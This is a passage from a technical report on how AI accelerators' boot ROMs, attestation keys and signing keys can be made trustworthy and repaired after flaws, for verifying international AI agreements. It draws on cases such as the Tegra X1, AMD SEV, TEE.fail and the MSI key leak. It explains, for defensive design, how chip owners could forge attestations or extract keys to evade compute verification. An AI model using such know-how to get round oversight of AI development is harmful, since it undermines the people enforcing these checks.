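Nvidia's Tegra X1, a processor for consoles and tablets, had no such earlier layer. In April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in its boot ROM's USB recovery mode, which technicians use when a device will not start normally. Someone with physical access to the device could use it to run firmware that Nvidia's customer had not approved. SiliconANGLE's *'Unpatchable' Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) lists the Nintendo Switch, Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield media player as affected devices. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* lists the flaw as affecting some Tegra processors released before 2016.

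Most of the devices known to be exposed were Switch consoles. Nintendo had already shipped more than 14.8 million apparently vulnerable consoles, according to Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable*. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* later put the number at nearly 20 million.

The Tegra X1's boot ROM could be patched with small corrections stored in a set of fuses, but another fuse, written at the end of production, blocked access to them. Katherine Temkin, who found the flaw with colleagues, concluded that the boot ROM could not be updated in consoles already sold. The factory could still use the patch fuses on new ones. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reports that a console hacker had found new units with protected chips by July 2018, before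 Nintendo's redesigned console reached the shops.

Cisco got a better result with the same processor, the Tegra X1, which it had used in four of its video-conferencing products. Cisco (2018) released updates that permanently disabled the recovery mode. The mode stays disabled even if a customer goes back to older software, probably because the update writes a fuse. The faulty code is still in the ROM, but an attacker can no longer reach it.

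Cisco's customers wanted the repair, but many of the people trying to break into a Switch owned the console. The hacker quoted by Engadget advised anyone who wanted a hackable console not to update. Chip verifiers may often face Nintendo's problem of owners who don't want the flaw repaired. They could require the update before issuing the next operating licence, but that would work only on owners who had not yet exploited the flaw.

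Apple has had this problem repeatedly. A boot ROM flaw that became public in September 2019 affected seven generations of its chips, from the A5 to the A11. These chips were in every iPhone from the 4S to the X, hundreds of millions of phones, and in some iPads, watches, music players and television boxes. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the American vulnerability-coordination centre CERT/CC, found that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity.

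Replacing hardware removes a known flaw, but the next generation can have an unknown one. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) covers the 2019 iPhone boot ROM flaw and mentions an earlier one that George Hotz found in 2010. It urges journalists, activists and politicians to buy phones with an A12 chip or later, which did not have the 2019 flaw. In June 2026, however, the research firm Paradigm Shift published a different boot ROM flaw in the A12 and A13. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that affected devices will stay vulnerable permanently. TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026) adds that two watch chips, the S4 and S5, are also affected. The A14 and later chips appear to be protected.

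The 2019 and 2026 flaws both require physical access to the device, and neither directly exposes the data that Apple's separate security processor protects. The 2019 attack's effects also end when the phone restarts. These limits are much less reassuring for a chip verifier than for someone worried about a stolen phone, because an accelerator's owner has physical access to the chip and can repeat the attack after every restart.

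### How little code has to stay fixed

MITRE's catalogue entry on unpatchable ROM code, *CWE-1310*, recommends that designers provide a way to patch it. It rates this remedy as only moderately effective, because some of the code that sets up the hardware and verifies patches will always be "not patchable". Patches to a boot ROM have to be signed, and a patch cannot safely replace the code that checks signatures unless something that runs earlier checks that patch. The AMD repair only moved this problem down to the Secure Processor.

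The code that has to stay fixed can be short. It needs to set up enough of the hardware to read the first firmware file, then hash the file, check its signature against the key in the fuses, compare its version with the recorded minimum and start the firmware. Operating licences, location checks and communication with the outside world can go in later layers, where engineers can correct them.

Designers often put more than this in ROM. The Tegra flaw and Apple's 2019 and 2026 flaws all depended on a USB recovery or update mode, which a chip does not need to check a signature. Attackers could not have used that route if the boot ROM had no USB support. Leaving it out makes corrupted firmware harder to repair, since a technician may have to rewrite the storage chip directly or return the whole board to its manufacturer. Data centres could probably accept this if each board carried a spare copy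 of the firmware, because they have technicians on site, unlike phone owners.

Formal verification can then give more confidence in what remains. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the code or circuit satisfies it in every case the specification covers, instead of testing a sample of cases. According to *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026), Intel uses formal verification, among other methods, to look for faults in how its hardware controls access. Formal verification takes specialist work, and someone has to decide what the specification should include.

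A proof about code also depends on assumptions about everything outside that code. According to TechRepublic, the 2026 Apple flaw combined two faults. A USB controller designed by Synopsys mishandled memory addresses, and a setting in Apple's boot ROM failed to contain the error. Someone proving the ROM code correct could have missed this by assuming that the controller worked correctly. Voltage glitching undermines proofs in a similar way, because it makes the processor stop executing the code as written.

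Patch points add flexibility but take up space on the chip, and whoever can write the patches can also change the root of trust. MITRE notes that patches held in fuses are limited in size and number. They suit a correction of a few instructions, not a new signature scheme. On the Tegra X1, locking the patch fuses at the factory protected the ROM from later tampering but also made a repair impossible. Leaving the fuses open to signed patches would have allowed some repairs, but only of flaws outside the code that checks the patches.

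The patch mechanism can also be faulty. MITRE gives an example from a chip design with deliberate errors, used in a 2021 hardware-hacking competition. The design included a second, patchable ROM and a switch to choose between it and the original, but both switch positions selected the original. Changing one signal name in the design file easily corrects this, but the correction can't be made in a finished chip.

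For a verification mechanism, the best first step is probably to remove features from the boot ROM, since nobody then has to prove those features correct or patch them. Formal verification makes most sense for the signature and version checks that remain, and patch points make most sense for hardware set-up code that is hard to test before the first chips arrive.

### AI and the discovery of flaws

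AI is making it easier for both designers and attackers to find flaws of this kind. The EDK II flaw is the clearest example from 2026. Google's Gemini-based review system found it in May, and an unreleased Anthropic model, working only from the source code, found it independently in early September, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). The faulty calculation dated from April 2008. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that maintainers had revised the code four times since then. Security auditors and automated tests that fed the code unusual inputs had also missed the error.

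A chip designer who ran the same kind of review on a boot ROM before manufacture could correct a flaw by editing a file. Designers also have an advantage over most attackers because they can read the source code and circuit descriptions, while attackers often have only the finished chip. It is hard to judge how much AI already helps at this stage, since manufacturers have little reason to publish mistakes they caught in time. Bryant reports that Intel mitigated 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024 and that its own researchers found all of them, but does not credit AI with any. Bryant works for Intel and was comparing its record with AMD's, so the figures are not a neutral measure of who finds hardware flaws.

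Hardware flaws in chips already in use may become easier to find, according to the same article. They have been hard to find, Bryant writes, because the work takes specialised knowledge of chip architecture. In 2024, every qualifying report from outsiders to Intel's reward programme concerned software or firmware rather than hardware. If AI models can supply that knowledge, many more people will be able to look for hardware flaws, including the owners of chips under verification.

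Whether discovering a flaw after sale is good or bad for the verifier depends on where the flaw is. A firmware flaw can be worth finding even if attackers learn of it, because engineers can remove it, though attackers may be able to exploit it until the update is installed. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that updates for the EDK II flaw were still rolling out in December, and ThreatRoundup counted three public repositories said to contain code for exploiting it, although nobody had reported a real attack. A boot ROM flaw that no earlier layer can contain leaves the chip exposed for its whole life, so the verifier learns only that it should stop trusting the chip's reports.

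Accelerators already in service are likely to be worse off, because their designers finished the boot ROMs before the current AI models existed, and attackers will be able to use those models' successors against the chips for years. Future chips should have fewer flaws at launch if manufacturers review them with AI, but a design that passes review in 2026 may still be used for frontier work in 2030, when attackers will have much better tools. This strengthens the case for a very small boot ROM, since a short program is easier to review exhaustively and a sound proof of its correctness will still hold as models improve.

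Keeping quiet about a flaw is also becoming a poor defence. Two companies, searching separately, found the same error within about four months of each other, after people had missed it for 18 years. One case is too little evidence to estimate how often this will happen, but a manufacturer that discovers a boot ROM flaw in chips it has already sold should plan for somebody else to find it soon.

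## How can a verifier trust a chip again after its flaw has been patched?

Patching a chip does not stop someone who has already copied its private key from impersonating it. Suppose a bug in version 6 of an accelerator's firmware lets the owner copy the private key that the chip uses to sign attestations. The owner then installs version 7, as the rules require. A laptop with the copied key can now sign a statement that the accelerator is running version 7 and doing permitted work, whatever the accelerator is really doing, and the signature will be valid. The version number is only a field in the message, so whoever has the key can write any number there.

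To restore trust, the patched chip has to sign with a key that nobody could have copied while the chip was vulnerable.

### AMD's lifelong attestation key

AMD's first server processors with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) had no such key. SEV encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others, so that the cloud company cannot read it. Before sending confidential data, the customer asks for proof that the server is a genuine AMD machine with SEV switched on. The proof depends on a chip endorsement key, which the processor derives from a secret in its fuses. AMD signs a certificate for each chip's key, stating that the public half belongs to a real AMD processor.

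Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, examined the firmware that produces this proof on Naples, the first generation of AMD's Epyc server processors. They found a mistake in how the firmware of AMD's Secure Processor checked signatures, which let them load altered firmware and use it to extract the endorsement keys of three processors. To prove they had the keys without publishing them, they used them to sign the title of their paper. Anyone can check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

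A dishonest cloud company with one of these keys could sell "protected" virtual machines on servers that had no SEV, and the customer's checks would all succeed. SEV lets a running virtual machine move between AMD servers, and the sending processor encrypts the machine's memory for any destination with a valid endorsement key. An administrator with a key from another processor could also pose as the destination and decrypt the memory, even if the sending server had no firmware flaw.

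AMD had already released corrected firmware, but its Naples processors had no rollback protection, so an attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version. AMD told Buhren and colleagues that it could write fuses to make the processors accept firmware signed with a different key, which would have blocked the old versions. The researchers looked at ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no evidence that AMD had done this.

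Even blocking the old firmware would not have been enough. The endorsement key did not depend on the firmware version, so a key copied beforehand would have stayed valid for the life of the processor. Customers could set a minimum version for SEV's programming interface, but the firmware itself enforced that minimum, and altered firmware could report any version. Buhren and colleagues concluded that software alone could not fix the problem on Naples.

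### Tying the key to the firmware version

A proposal for later AMD processors would make the endorsement key depend on the firmware version. The boot ROM would combine the fuse secret with the version number of the first firmware component, pass on the result, and block access to the fuse secret itself. The first component would do the same with the version number of the second, and the endorsement key would be derived from that result. AMD's server would repeat the calculation and issue a separate certificate for each combination of versions. A customer who insisted on version 7 would check the proof against the version 7 certificate, and a key stolen from version 6 would not match.

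AMD introduced version-bound keys with Milan, its third Epyc generation. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the key as unique to each chip running a specific set of firmware versions. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that AMD derives the key with a chain of hashes.

The chain starts from a top secret, K<sub>N</sub>, where N is the highest version number the chip will ever support. Each lower secret is the hash of the one above it:

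K<sub>v</sub> = H(K<sub>v+1</sub>)

Suppose N is 10. When the chip starts with version 4 of its firmware, the boot ROM hashes K<sub>10</sub> six times to get K<sub>4</sub>. The boot ROM passes K<sub>4</sub> to the firmware, which uses it to derive its signing key, and blocks access to K<sub>10</sub> until the next restart. Version 4 can compute K<sub>3</sub> by hashing K<sub>4</sub> once more, but version 3 cannot compute K<sub>4</sub> from K<sub>3</sub>, because reversing a sound hash function is infeasible.

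Suppose a thief copies K<sub>3</sub> through a bug in version 3. The thief can also compute K<sub>2</sub>, K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>0</sub>, and can forge attestations for all four versions. The manufacturer fixes the bug in version 4, and the verifier stops accepting anything older. If the chip has no rollback protection, its owner can reinstall version 3, but this only yields K<sub>3</sub> again, which the verifier no longer accepts, so the owner cannot pass version 3 off as version 4.

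Anati (2016) explains in *TEE*, a presentation on Intel's version of the idea, that new firmware can compute old keys so that updated software can read data it encrypted before the update. But this means a leak from a later version also exposes all the earlier keys. In Buhren and colleagues' design, each key comes separately from the fuse secret, so a leak at version 7 would not reveal the key for version 6.

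### What the chain assumes

The chain works only if the secret at the top stays hidden. The boot ROM must read the version number from the signed part of the firmware file and check the signature correctly. If an attacker defeats that check and loads altered firmware labelled version 10, the boot ROM will release K<sub>10</sub>. Shen and Qin report that researchers did essentially this in 2021 by voltage glitching, and that the method worked on AMD's designs up to Milan.

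The manufacturer's records need protection too. To issue certificates for later versions, the manufacturer must know each chip's topmost secret or already have the public keys. Intel, for example, stores root keys for servers with several processors so that it can calculate their later public keys. Anyone who stole such root keys could impersonate every machine they belong to.

The designers also have to set the maximum number of versions before the first chip leaves the factory, since K<sub>11</sub> cannot be computed from K<sub>10</sub>. They can set it high, because a few hundred hashes add very little to the start-up time. AMD's chain has room for versions 0 to 255. Intel numbers its security recoveries, and the count rose from 17 in February 2024 to 21 in February 2026. At that rate of two a year, 255 versions would last more than a century.

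Keeping the top secret hidden has proved much harder. Shen and Qin recovered it from a Milan processor without physical access. They first used a boot ROM flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run altered firmware. They then exploited the fuses that hold the secret, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. An attacker who repeats this can forge attestations for any firmware version, so raising the version number no longer helps.

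AMD responded in April 2026 that no action seemed necessary, since the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because versioned keys are meant to keep the current firmware trustworthy even when an attacker can run old, vulnerable versions. Shen and Qin report that AMD's fix for the 2021 flaw relied on these keys.

### DICE and Intel's recovery procedure

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, ties the key to the firmware's exact contents. The group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2018) describes a value derived from a secret unique to the device and a condensed form, in practice a hash, of the first code that can change. Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* explains that each stage then combines its own secret with the hash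 of the next firmware file to make the next secret, and signs a certificate that includes that file's measurement.

Any change to a firmware file therefore makes the chip derive different secrets from that point on. If the code that computes the hash is sound, altered firmware gets a key that the verifier does not recognise, even if a faulty signature check let it load. AMD derives keys from version numbers instead, so altered firmware that keeps a genuine version number gets the genuine key.

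DICE is less convenient for the manufacturer. Shen and Qin point out that the chip can no longer attest under an older version, and that two releases can no longer share one security version number, the counter a manufacturer raises when an update fixes a security flaw. AMD can issue certificates for version numbers it has not used yet, so customers can fetch them before an update arrives. DICE does not allow this because it relies on the firmware's hash, which cannot be computed until the firmware is finished. Rivals might accept this inconvenience in an agreement, because they would want to know exactly which file a chip is running.

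Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines a certification key that is unique to the processor and its current security level. After fixing a flaw, Intel follows a formal recovery procedure in which it issues new certificates and new reference data. Verifiers use the reference data to decide whether a machine is up to date.

A verifier who uses Intel's default setting can accept an unpatched server for up to a year after Intel discloses a flaw. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives two dates for each recovery. Verifiers who ask for early data get it on the day of disclosure, while the default setting provides it 12 months later. Intel disclosed its latest listed recovery on 10 February 2026, so a verifier using the default could still accept a server without those fixes until 10 February 2027. The delay presumably gives owners time to update, but a verifier who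 suspects the owner should choose the early data.

### Physical access and TEE.fail

Version-bound keys work only if the patched firmware can keep its new key secret, and an owner with physical access may be able to extract that key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area meant to keep data safe even from the server's owner. In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attached a device to the memory of current Intel and AMD servers and recorded the memory traffic. From it they extracted secret keys, including attestation keys from some fully updated machines whose status was "trusted". The equipment reportedly cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

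An update that raises the version number would give such a machine a new key, but the owner could extract that key in the same way. The attack did not depend on outdated firmware, so a verifier cannot tell from the machine's version number whether its key is still secret.

The researchers also used stolen processor keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI work and run that work outside any protected area, without having to open the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100's confidential-computing mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so a compromise there also undermines the GPU's guarantees.

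The accelerator's own keys may be harder to reach. Gu and colleagues think probing the memory inside a modern GPU's package would be difficult and would probably ruin the chip. But if someone obtained the H100's identity key, no update could change it, because Nvidia writes it into fuses at the factory.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a repair. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. That exclusion leaves out a chip verifier's main opponent, the chip's owner.

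### Which past attestations become doubtful

For an agreement that relies on attestations, the damage depends on which secret leaked.

| What the owner may have copied | Which attestations become doubtful | What can end the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The key for one firmware version, in a hash chain | Those signed with that version's key or an older one | A patched version with a new key |
| A key that lasts as long as the chip | All later ones from that chip | A new key enrolled in person, if the chip can make one, or a new chip |
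| The top secret of a hash chain | All later ones from that chip, whatever the version | The same |
| Any key exposed by physical access | All those made since the owner could first open the machine unobserved | A new key and physical protection from then on |

Suppose a manufacturer releases version 3 in January 2027 with a bug that exposes its key. Researchers report the bug in March 2028, and the verifier requires version 4 from June. The owner may have found the bug on the day of release, so the verifier has to doubt all 17 months of attestations since then, including those from before the report. Attestations from before January 2027 are still good if the verifier has its own dated record of receiving them. Without that record, a file dated 2026 that turns up later can't be trusted, because a thief who has K<sub>3</sub> can also sign as version 2. Verifiers can guard against this by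 sending a fresh random number for each attestation to include and keeping a log of the replies.

A doubtful attestation may still be true, and how much an owner could have hidden depends partly on how many keys they had to steal. Buhren and colleagues needed only one, because a customer would accept any genuine AMD processor. If the verifier keeps a register of declared chips and expects an answer from each, one stolen key can conceal the activity of only one accelerator. A bug that software can exploit may still let an owner collect thousands of keys automatically, but physical extraction takes labour. If a technician needed a day for each server with eight accelerators, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would take 1,250 working days, or 25 days for a team of 50. A state could pay for such a team, but it would have to trust all 50 people to keep quiet.

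### Revocation, re-enrolment and inspection

Intel and AMD publish revocation lists of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. The TEE.fail researchers built an automated service that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists so that these attestations would fail verification, but verifiers had to download the update. Intel warned that a sample checking tool supplied with the service contained an old list and would keep accepting the fakes.

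Intel could revoke the key because the researchers had reported their work and were using the key in public. An owner who wants to evade an agreement will do neither, so revocation lists will mostly catch people who are careless with stolen keys.

The certificate format can also make revocation difficult. AMD gives all its versioned-key certificates the serial number zero, and standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so AMD's list apparently cannot single out one chip. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a compromised processor, but copies already downloaded remain valid for seven years from issue. A verifier can still reject that processor by keeping its own list of compromised hardware identifiers, because each certificate contains the processor's identifier.

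A revoked chip can still compute. Its owner might welcome revocation if the verifier then stopped counting the chip and the owner could use it to train models unobserved. The agreement would need to require owners to hand over revoked chips or keep them under inspection.

Re-enrolment gives a chip a new key that verifiers will accept. If only the key for one firmware version has leaked, the manufacturer can re-enrol the chip remotely. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* describes an older system in which a program on the computer automatically requests new keys after a security update. Intel's registration service for multi-processor servers first checks that the request comes from a genuine machine that Intel has not revoked. However, an attacker who has stolen the secret used in that check can pass it and enrol an impostor in place of the real machine.

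An inspector would then have to enrol the chip in person. The inspector could start the machine from a trusted copy of the firmware, have the chip generate a new key internally, record the public half and seal the enclosure before leaving. This works only if the chip can create and protect a new identity key and the owner has not found a way to subvert its boot ROM.

If a chip's identity key is fixed in fuses, a seal has to be in place before the owner first gets unsupervised access, and inspectors have to check it from then on. A user called Elod asked on Intel's support forum (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*) whether an audit and a physical seal could ensure that a processor's key was safe. Elod noted that someone could have extracted the key months or years earlier, for instance from a processor later sold second-hand. A seal applied after that would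 not stop the thief from using the key.

If that chance has passed, the verifier needs evidence that does not depend on the chip's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that insecure AI chips may need replacing, but also describe largely independent checks. Devices outside the chips could record network traffic or power use, and inspectors could interview staff or hear from whistleblowers. Some of these devices could be added to existing hardware, although they still need development. From the day they were installed, they could show whether a cluster was behaving as its owner claimed, but for the 17 doubtful months in the example, the verifier would have to rely on people who were there and whatever independent records already existed.

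## How can signing keys be replaced in chips already sold?

Someone who steals the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can sign firmware that skips the operating licence check, and every chip that accepts that key will run it. Stealing an accelerator's private key lets the thief impersonate only that accelerator.

After such a theft, the chips must stop accepting the old public key and accept a new one. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) recommends an update mechanism that can replace the public key embedded in a device. That works for keys held in firmware, but no update can overwrite the key that the boot ROM relies on, because it is anchored in the ROM or in fuses.

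### How a chip stores spare keys

Designers get round this by giving the chip several keys at the factory and a way to cancel them one at a time. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started for data-centre chips, fits a whole list of keys behind one hash. Each firmware file includes the list, which contains a hash of every public key the manufacturer may use. The boot ROM specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, sets out the checks:

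1. The boot ROM hashes the list and compares the result with the hash in the chip's fuses.
2. It hashes the public key that the file presents as active and compares the result with the matching entry in the list.
3. It reads the revocation fuse for that entry and rejects the file if the fuse is set.
4. It uses the active key to check the signature on the firmware.

Caliptra's list of signing keys has room for four conventional keys, plus four or 32 keys, depending on the type, for a second signature meant to resist quantum computers. Firmware needs both signatures. Storing 36 key hashes separately would take 13,824 fuse bits. Caliptra instead stores one 384-bit hash of the whole list and uses 36 more bits for revocation.

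Nobody can add a key to the list later, because that would change the list's hash. Every replacement key has to exist before the chip leaves the factory, and its private half has to stay secret until someone needs it, perhaps years later. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* notes the same limit for devices without network access.

OpenTitan, another open design, stores the public keys themselves. *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes four key slots for each of two signature types. One slot in each set is for testing and for chips that customers return, which leaves three for normal use. The factory locks the keys, but the status of each slot can still change from blank to provisioned to revoked. Early start-up code has to block later software from writing to the fuses that record this status, since malicious code could otherwise disable the chip by revoking its keys.

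### What four slots can survive

Suppose a chip has four production keys, A to D, and the manufacturer begins by signing with A.

| Event | Manufacturer's response | Keys still safe to use |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies A | Sign new firmware with B, then revoke A | B, C, D |
| A thief copies B | Sign with C, then revoke B | C, D |
| A thief copies C | Sign with D, then revoke C | D |
| A thief copies D | Leave D valid, so the thief can sign firmware too, or revoke D, so the chip cannot start again | None |

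The chip can survive three key thefts, or two if it has three production slots like OpenTitan's. If the manufacturer instead loses D, through a fire or a forgotten password, the chip keeps running its installed firmware but nobody can sign another update. Any flaw in the firmware that D's signature protects then becomes permanent, even if engineers know how to fix it.

These numbers apply only if the keys are stolen separately. If the manufacturer keeps all four private keys in one safe, a burglar can steal them all at once. The chip has to install the new firmware and replace its spare copy before it revokes key A, as it does before raising its minimum version. Caliptra also needs a full restart to change keys, because an update installed while it is running must be signed with the same key as the firmware from the last full start.

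Revocation is harder when the chip's owner is the adversary. An owner who has obtained key A can install forged firmware before the release signed with key B arrives, and that firmware will never set A's revocation fuse.

The verifier can still require proof of the change. When Caliptra derives the key for its attestations, it mixes in the key that signed the firmware and that key's position in the list. Firmware signed with A therefore cannot produce an attestation that appears to come from firmware signed with B. If the B release sets A's revocation fuse before attesting, a valid attestation from it also shows that A no longer works on that chip. The verifier would have to treat chips that never send such an attestation as compromised.

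### Root keys and everyday keys

Engineers and build machines use a signing key for every release, which gives thieves many chances to copy it. A manufacturer can reduce this risk to the fused keys by using them much less often. It keeps a root key offline, in a secure device in a vault, and uses it only to sign a key manifest, a short file that names the current everyday key. The everyday key signs the firmware. The chip checks the manifest against its fuses, then checks the firmware against the manifest. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware specifications, includes a key-manifest procedure in its secure boot requirements.

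If someone steals the everyday key, the manufacturer takes the root key out of the vault and signs a manifest with a higher version number and a new everyday key. The chip records the new number in fuses and rejects older manifests. A counter of 64 fuses would allow 64 replacements without using up a root slot, and the new keys can be created after the chip is sold. The theft of a root key is as serious as before, but the root key is much harder to steal because it leaves the vault only once every few years.

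OpenTitan applies a similar idea to the chip owner's keys, which are separate from the maker's. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* explains that start-up code accepts a new owner's public keys if the previous owner or the chip's creator has endorsed them. The drafters of an agreement on AI chips would probably want to restrict the previous owner's right to endorse new keys, as that owner might be the party under verification.

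### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software updates that assumes thieves will eventually get some of the keys. Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues published its principles in 2010. It divides signing among four roles:

- Root keys sign a file that lists the current keys for every role.
- Targets keys sign the hashes of the update files.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of current versions, so an attacker cannot combine old files with new ones.
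- Timestamp keys sign a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest, so an attacker cannot hide a new release for long.

The timestamp key usually has to be on a server that is always online, where theft is most likely. A thief who has only that key cannot sign a malicious update.

The root role normally has several keys and a threshold. Suppose there are five root keys and a valid root file needs signatures from any three. A thief with two keys cannot sign a valid root file, and the holders can still sign one after losing two keys. In general, a k-of-n root survives the theft of k − 1 keys or the loss of n − k.

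To replace a stolen root key, the holders write a new root file and sign it with at least three keys from the old list and three from the new one. A device that trusts version 4 of the file uses it to check version 5, then uses version 5 to check version 6, so it can reach the latest version even after years offline. The holders can replace keys any number of times, whereas a chip with four slots allows only three replacements. But a thief who has three root keys at once can issue a root file that lists only the thief's own keys. Devices that accept it will then reject files signed by the real holders, and someone will have to reset each device by other means.

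TUF needs some adaptation for an accelerator. It keeps the latest root file in rewritable storage, where an owner could restore an old copy that still lists a stolen key. To prevent this, the chip would need to record the root version in fuses. Checking several signatures and a chain of root files would also add code to the boot ROM, where mistakes are permanent. A designer could leave the boot ROM with a few fused keys and put the TUF-style check in the first layer of firmware, although someone who stole a fused key could then replace that layer.

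### Three leaks

Manufacturers have had to deal with exposed keys several times since 2022. The product counts for MSI and PKfail come from Binarly, a firmware analysis company.

| Case | Could the key be replaced? | Devices affected | What slowed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Yes, and Nvidia already had newer ones | Potentially any Windows PC that accepted old drivers | Blocking the old certificates could also block genuine drivers |
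| MSI, 2023 | Not where fuses held the key's hash | 116 product models | It would take new hardware |
| PKfail, 2024 | Yes, with new firmware | Nearly 900 product models | Each maker had to update each model |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes, on most PCs | Windows devices made since 2012 | Faulty firmware, makers' approval and discontinued models |

The MSI leak comes closest to the worst case for a chip. In spring 2023, an extortion group published files stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, including private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's start-up firmware before it runs. Boot Guard uses a root key to approve an everyday key, and the root key's hash is stored in fuses. MSI could have replaced the everyday keys if only those had leaked, but Binarly reported that the stolen files included both kinds. The fuses had no room for a new root key's hash, so MSI could only advise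 customers to download firmware from its official website. That advice helps protect people who want genuine firmware, but an accelerator's owner who wanted to run forged firmware would ignore it.

PKfail involved the platform key, the PC maker's key at the top of the Secure Boot system. It authorises changes to a second key, the key enrolment key, which in turn authorises changes to the lists of trusted and revoked signers. The firmware supplier AMI had given PC makers a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", expecting them to replace it. Many shipped it instead, and in 2022 somebody published the private half of one such key on GitHub, protected by a four-character password. Binarly found test keys in firmware released as early as 2012 and as late as 2024. The platform key is in rewritable memory, so the makers could replace it, but each model needed its own firmware release, and they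 had little reason to produce one for models they no longer supported.

The extortion group Lapsus$ stole and leaked two Nvidia code-signing certificates used for Windows drivers, but it is not known to have taken the keys for GPU firmware. Within days, criminals were using the certificates to sign malware. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Nvidia had stopped using their keys years earlier, so computers had to be told to reject the old keys, and no new ones were needed. Microsoft at first pointed administrators to a policy setting that could control which Nvidia drivers would load.

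### The replacement of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

The largest replacement so far was planned in advance. Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011, and the company warned that any Windows device made since 2012 might contain them. Its *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* gives 24 June 2026 as the expiry date for the certificate used to approve changes to the lists of signers, and 19 October for the one used to sign the Windows boot loader. A third certificate, used for other companies' start-up software, expired on 27 June.

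Microsoft created the replacement certificates in 2023. It grouped PCs by model and firmware version, and updated a group automatically only once it had enough evidence that the update would work. The first group received the certificates in January 2026, according to Microsoft's rollout log (2026). Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026) reports that by June the automatic update covered most supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data, and puts the length of the phased rollout at nearly two years.

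PC makers' firmware caused much of the delay. HP's firmware updates in April left some business laptops and workstations unable to start, or repeatedly prompting for a disk-recovery key, when they tried to apply the new certificates, and HP had to publish corrected firmware. Microsoft paused the change on models with known faults. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reported in July that some older devices might never be able to install the new certificates.

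Microsoft also could not make the whole change alone. Microsoft (2026) explained in a June support note that only the PC's maker can authorise changes at the root level. Some makers had stopped supporting the model or could no longer provide the firmware. Windows Latest describes an error that appears when no new key enrolment key has been signed with the machine's platform key, which is common on some virtual machines.

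Even so, Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) found in November that no PCs had stopped booting after the deadlines passed. PCs without the new certificates still run the last boot loader signed with the old one, but that boot loader will get no more security fixes. Microsoft said in June that these PCs would still install Windows feature updates, but Digital Matters reports that Microsoft's October guidance rules out future major releases. There appears to be no public count of these PCs, though Windows Latest expected only a very small number of very old machines to be permanently unable to update automatically.

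The PCs kept working largely because their firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a signature. A thief with one of the 2011 private keys could therefore still sign start-up code, even after expiry, for any PC that has the old certificate and has not revoked it. The 2026 programme mainly added new keys and could leave the old ones in place while machines were updated. After a theft, the manufacturer also has to remove the old key, which can stop a machine from starting if its software still depends on that key. The manufacturer may also have to do this without warning, whereas Microsoft knew the expiry dates 15 years ahead.

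Accelerators should be easier to update than PCs in some ways, because one manufacturer can control the whole chain of keys and there are far fewer models to test. The main obstacle would be an owner who wants the chip to keep accepting the stolen key. A manufacturer could find technical faults like HP's before an emergency by replacing its everyday signing key on a regular schedule. With a key manifest, each scheduled replacement uses one step of a counter. If the fused keys sign firmware directly, each replacement that revokes a key uses up one of the few spares.

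## How can a broken cryptographic algorithm be replaced?

Spare keys help when a thief copies one key, but they are little use if someone breaks the signature algorithm itself. An attacker could then forge signatures without stealing anything, typically by computing the private key from the public key, which manufacturers distribute in certificates and firmware files. Every key that uses the algorithm would become weak, including each accelerator's own attestation key.

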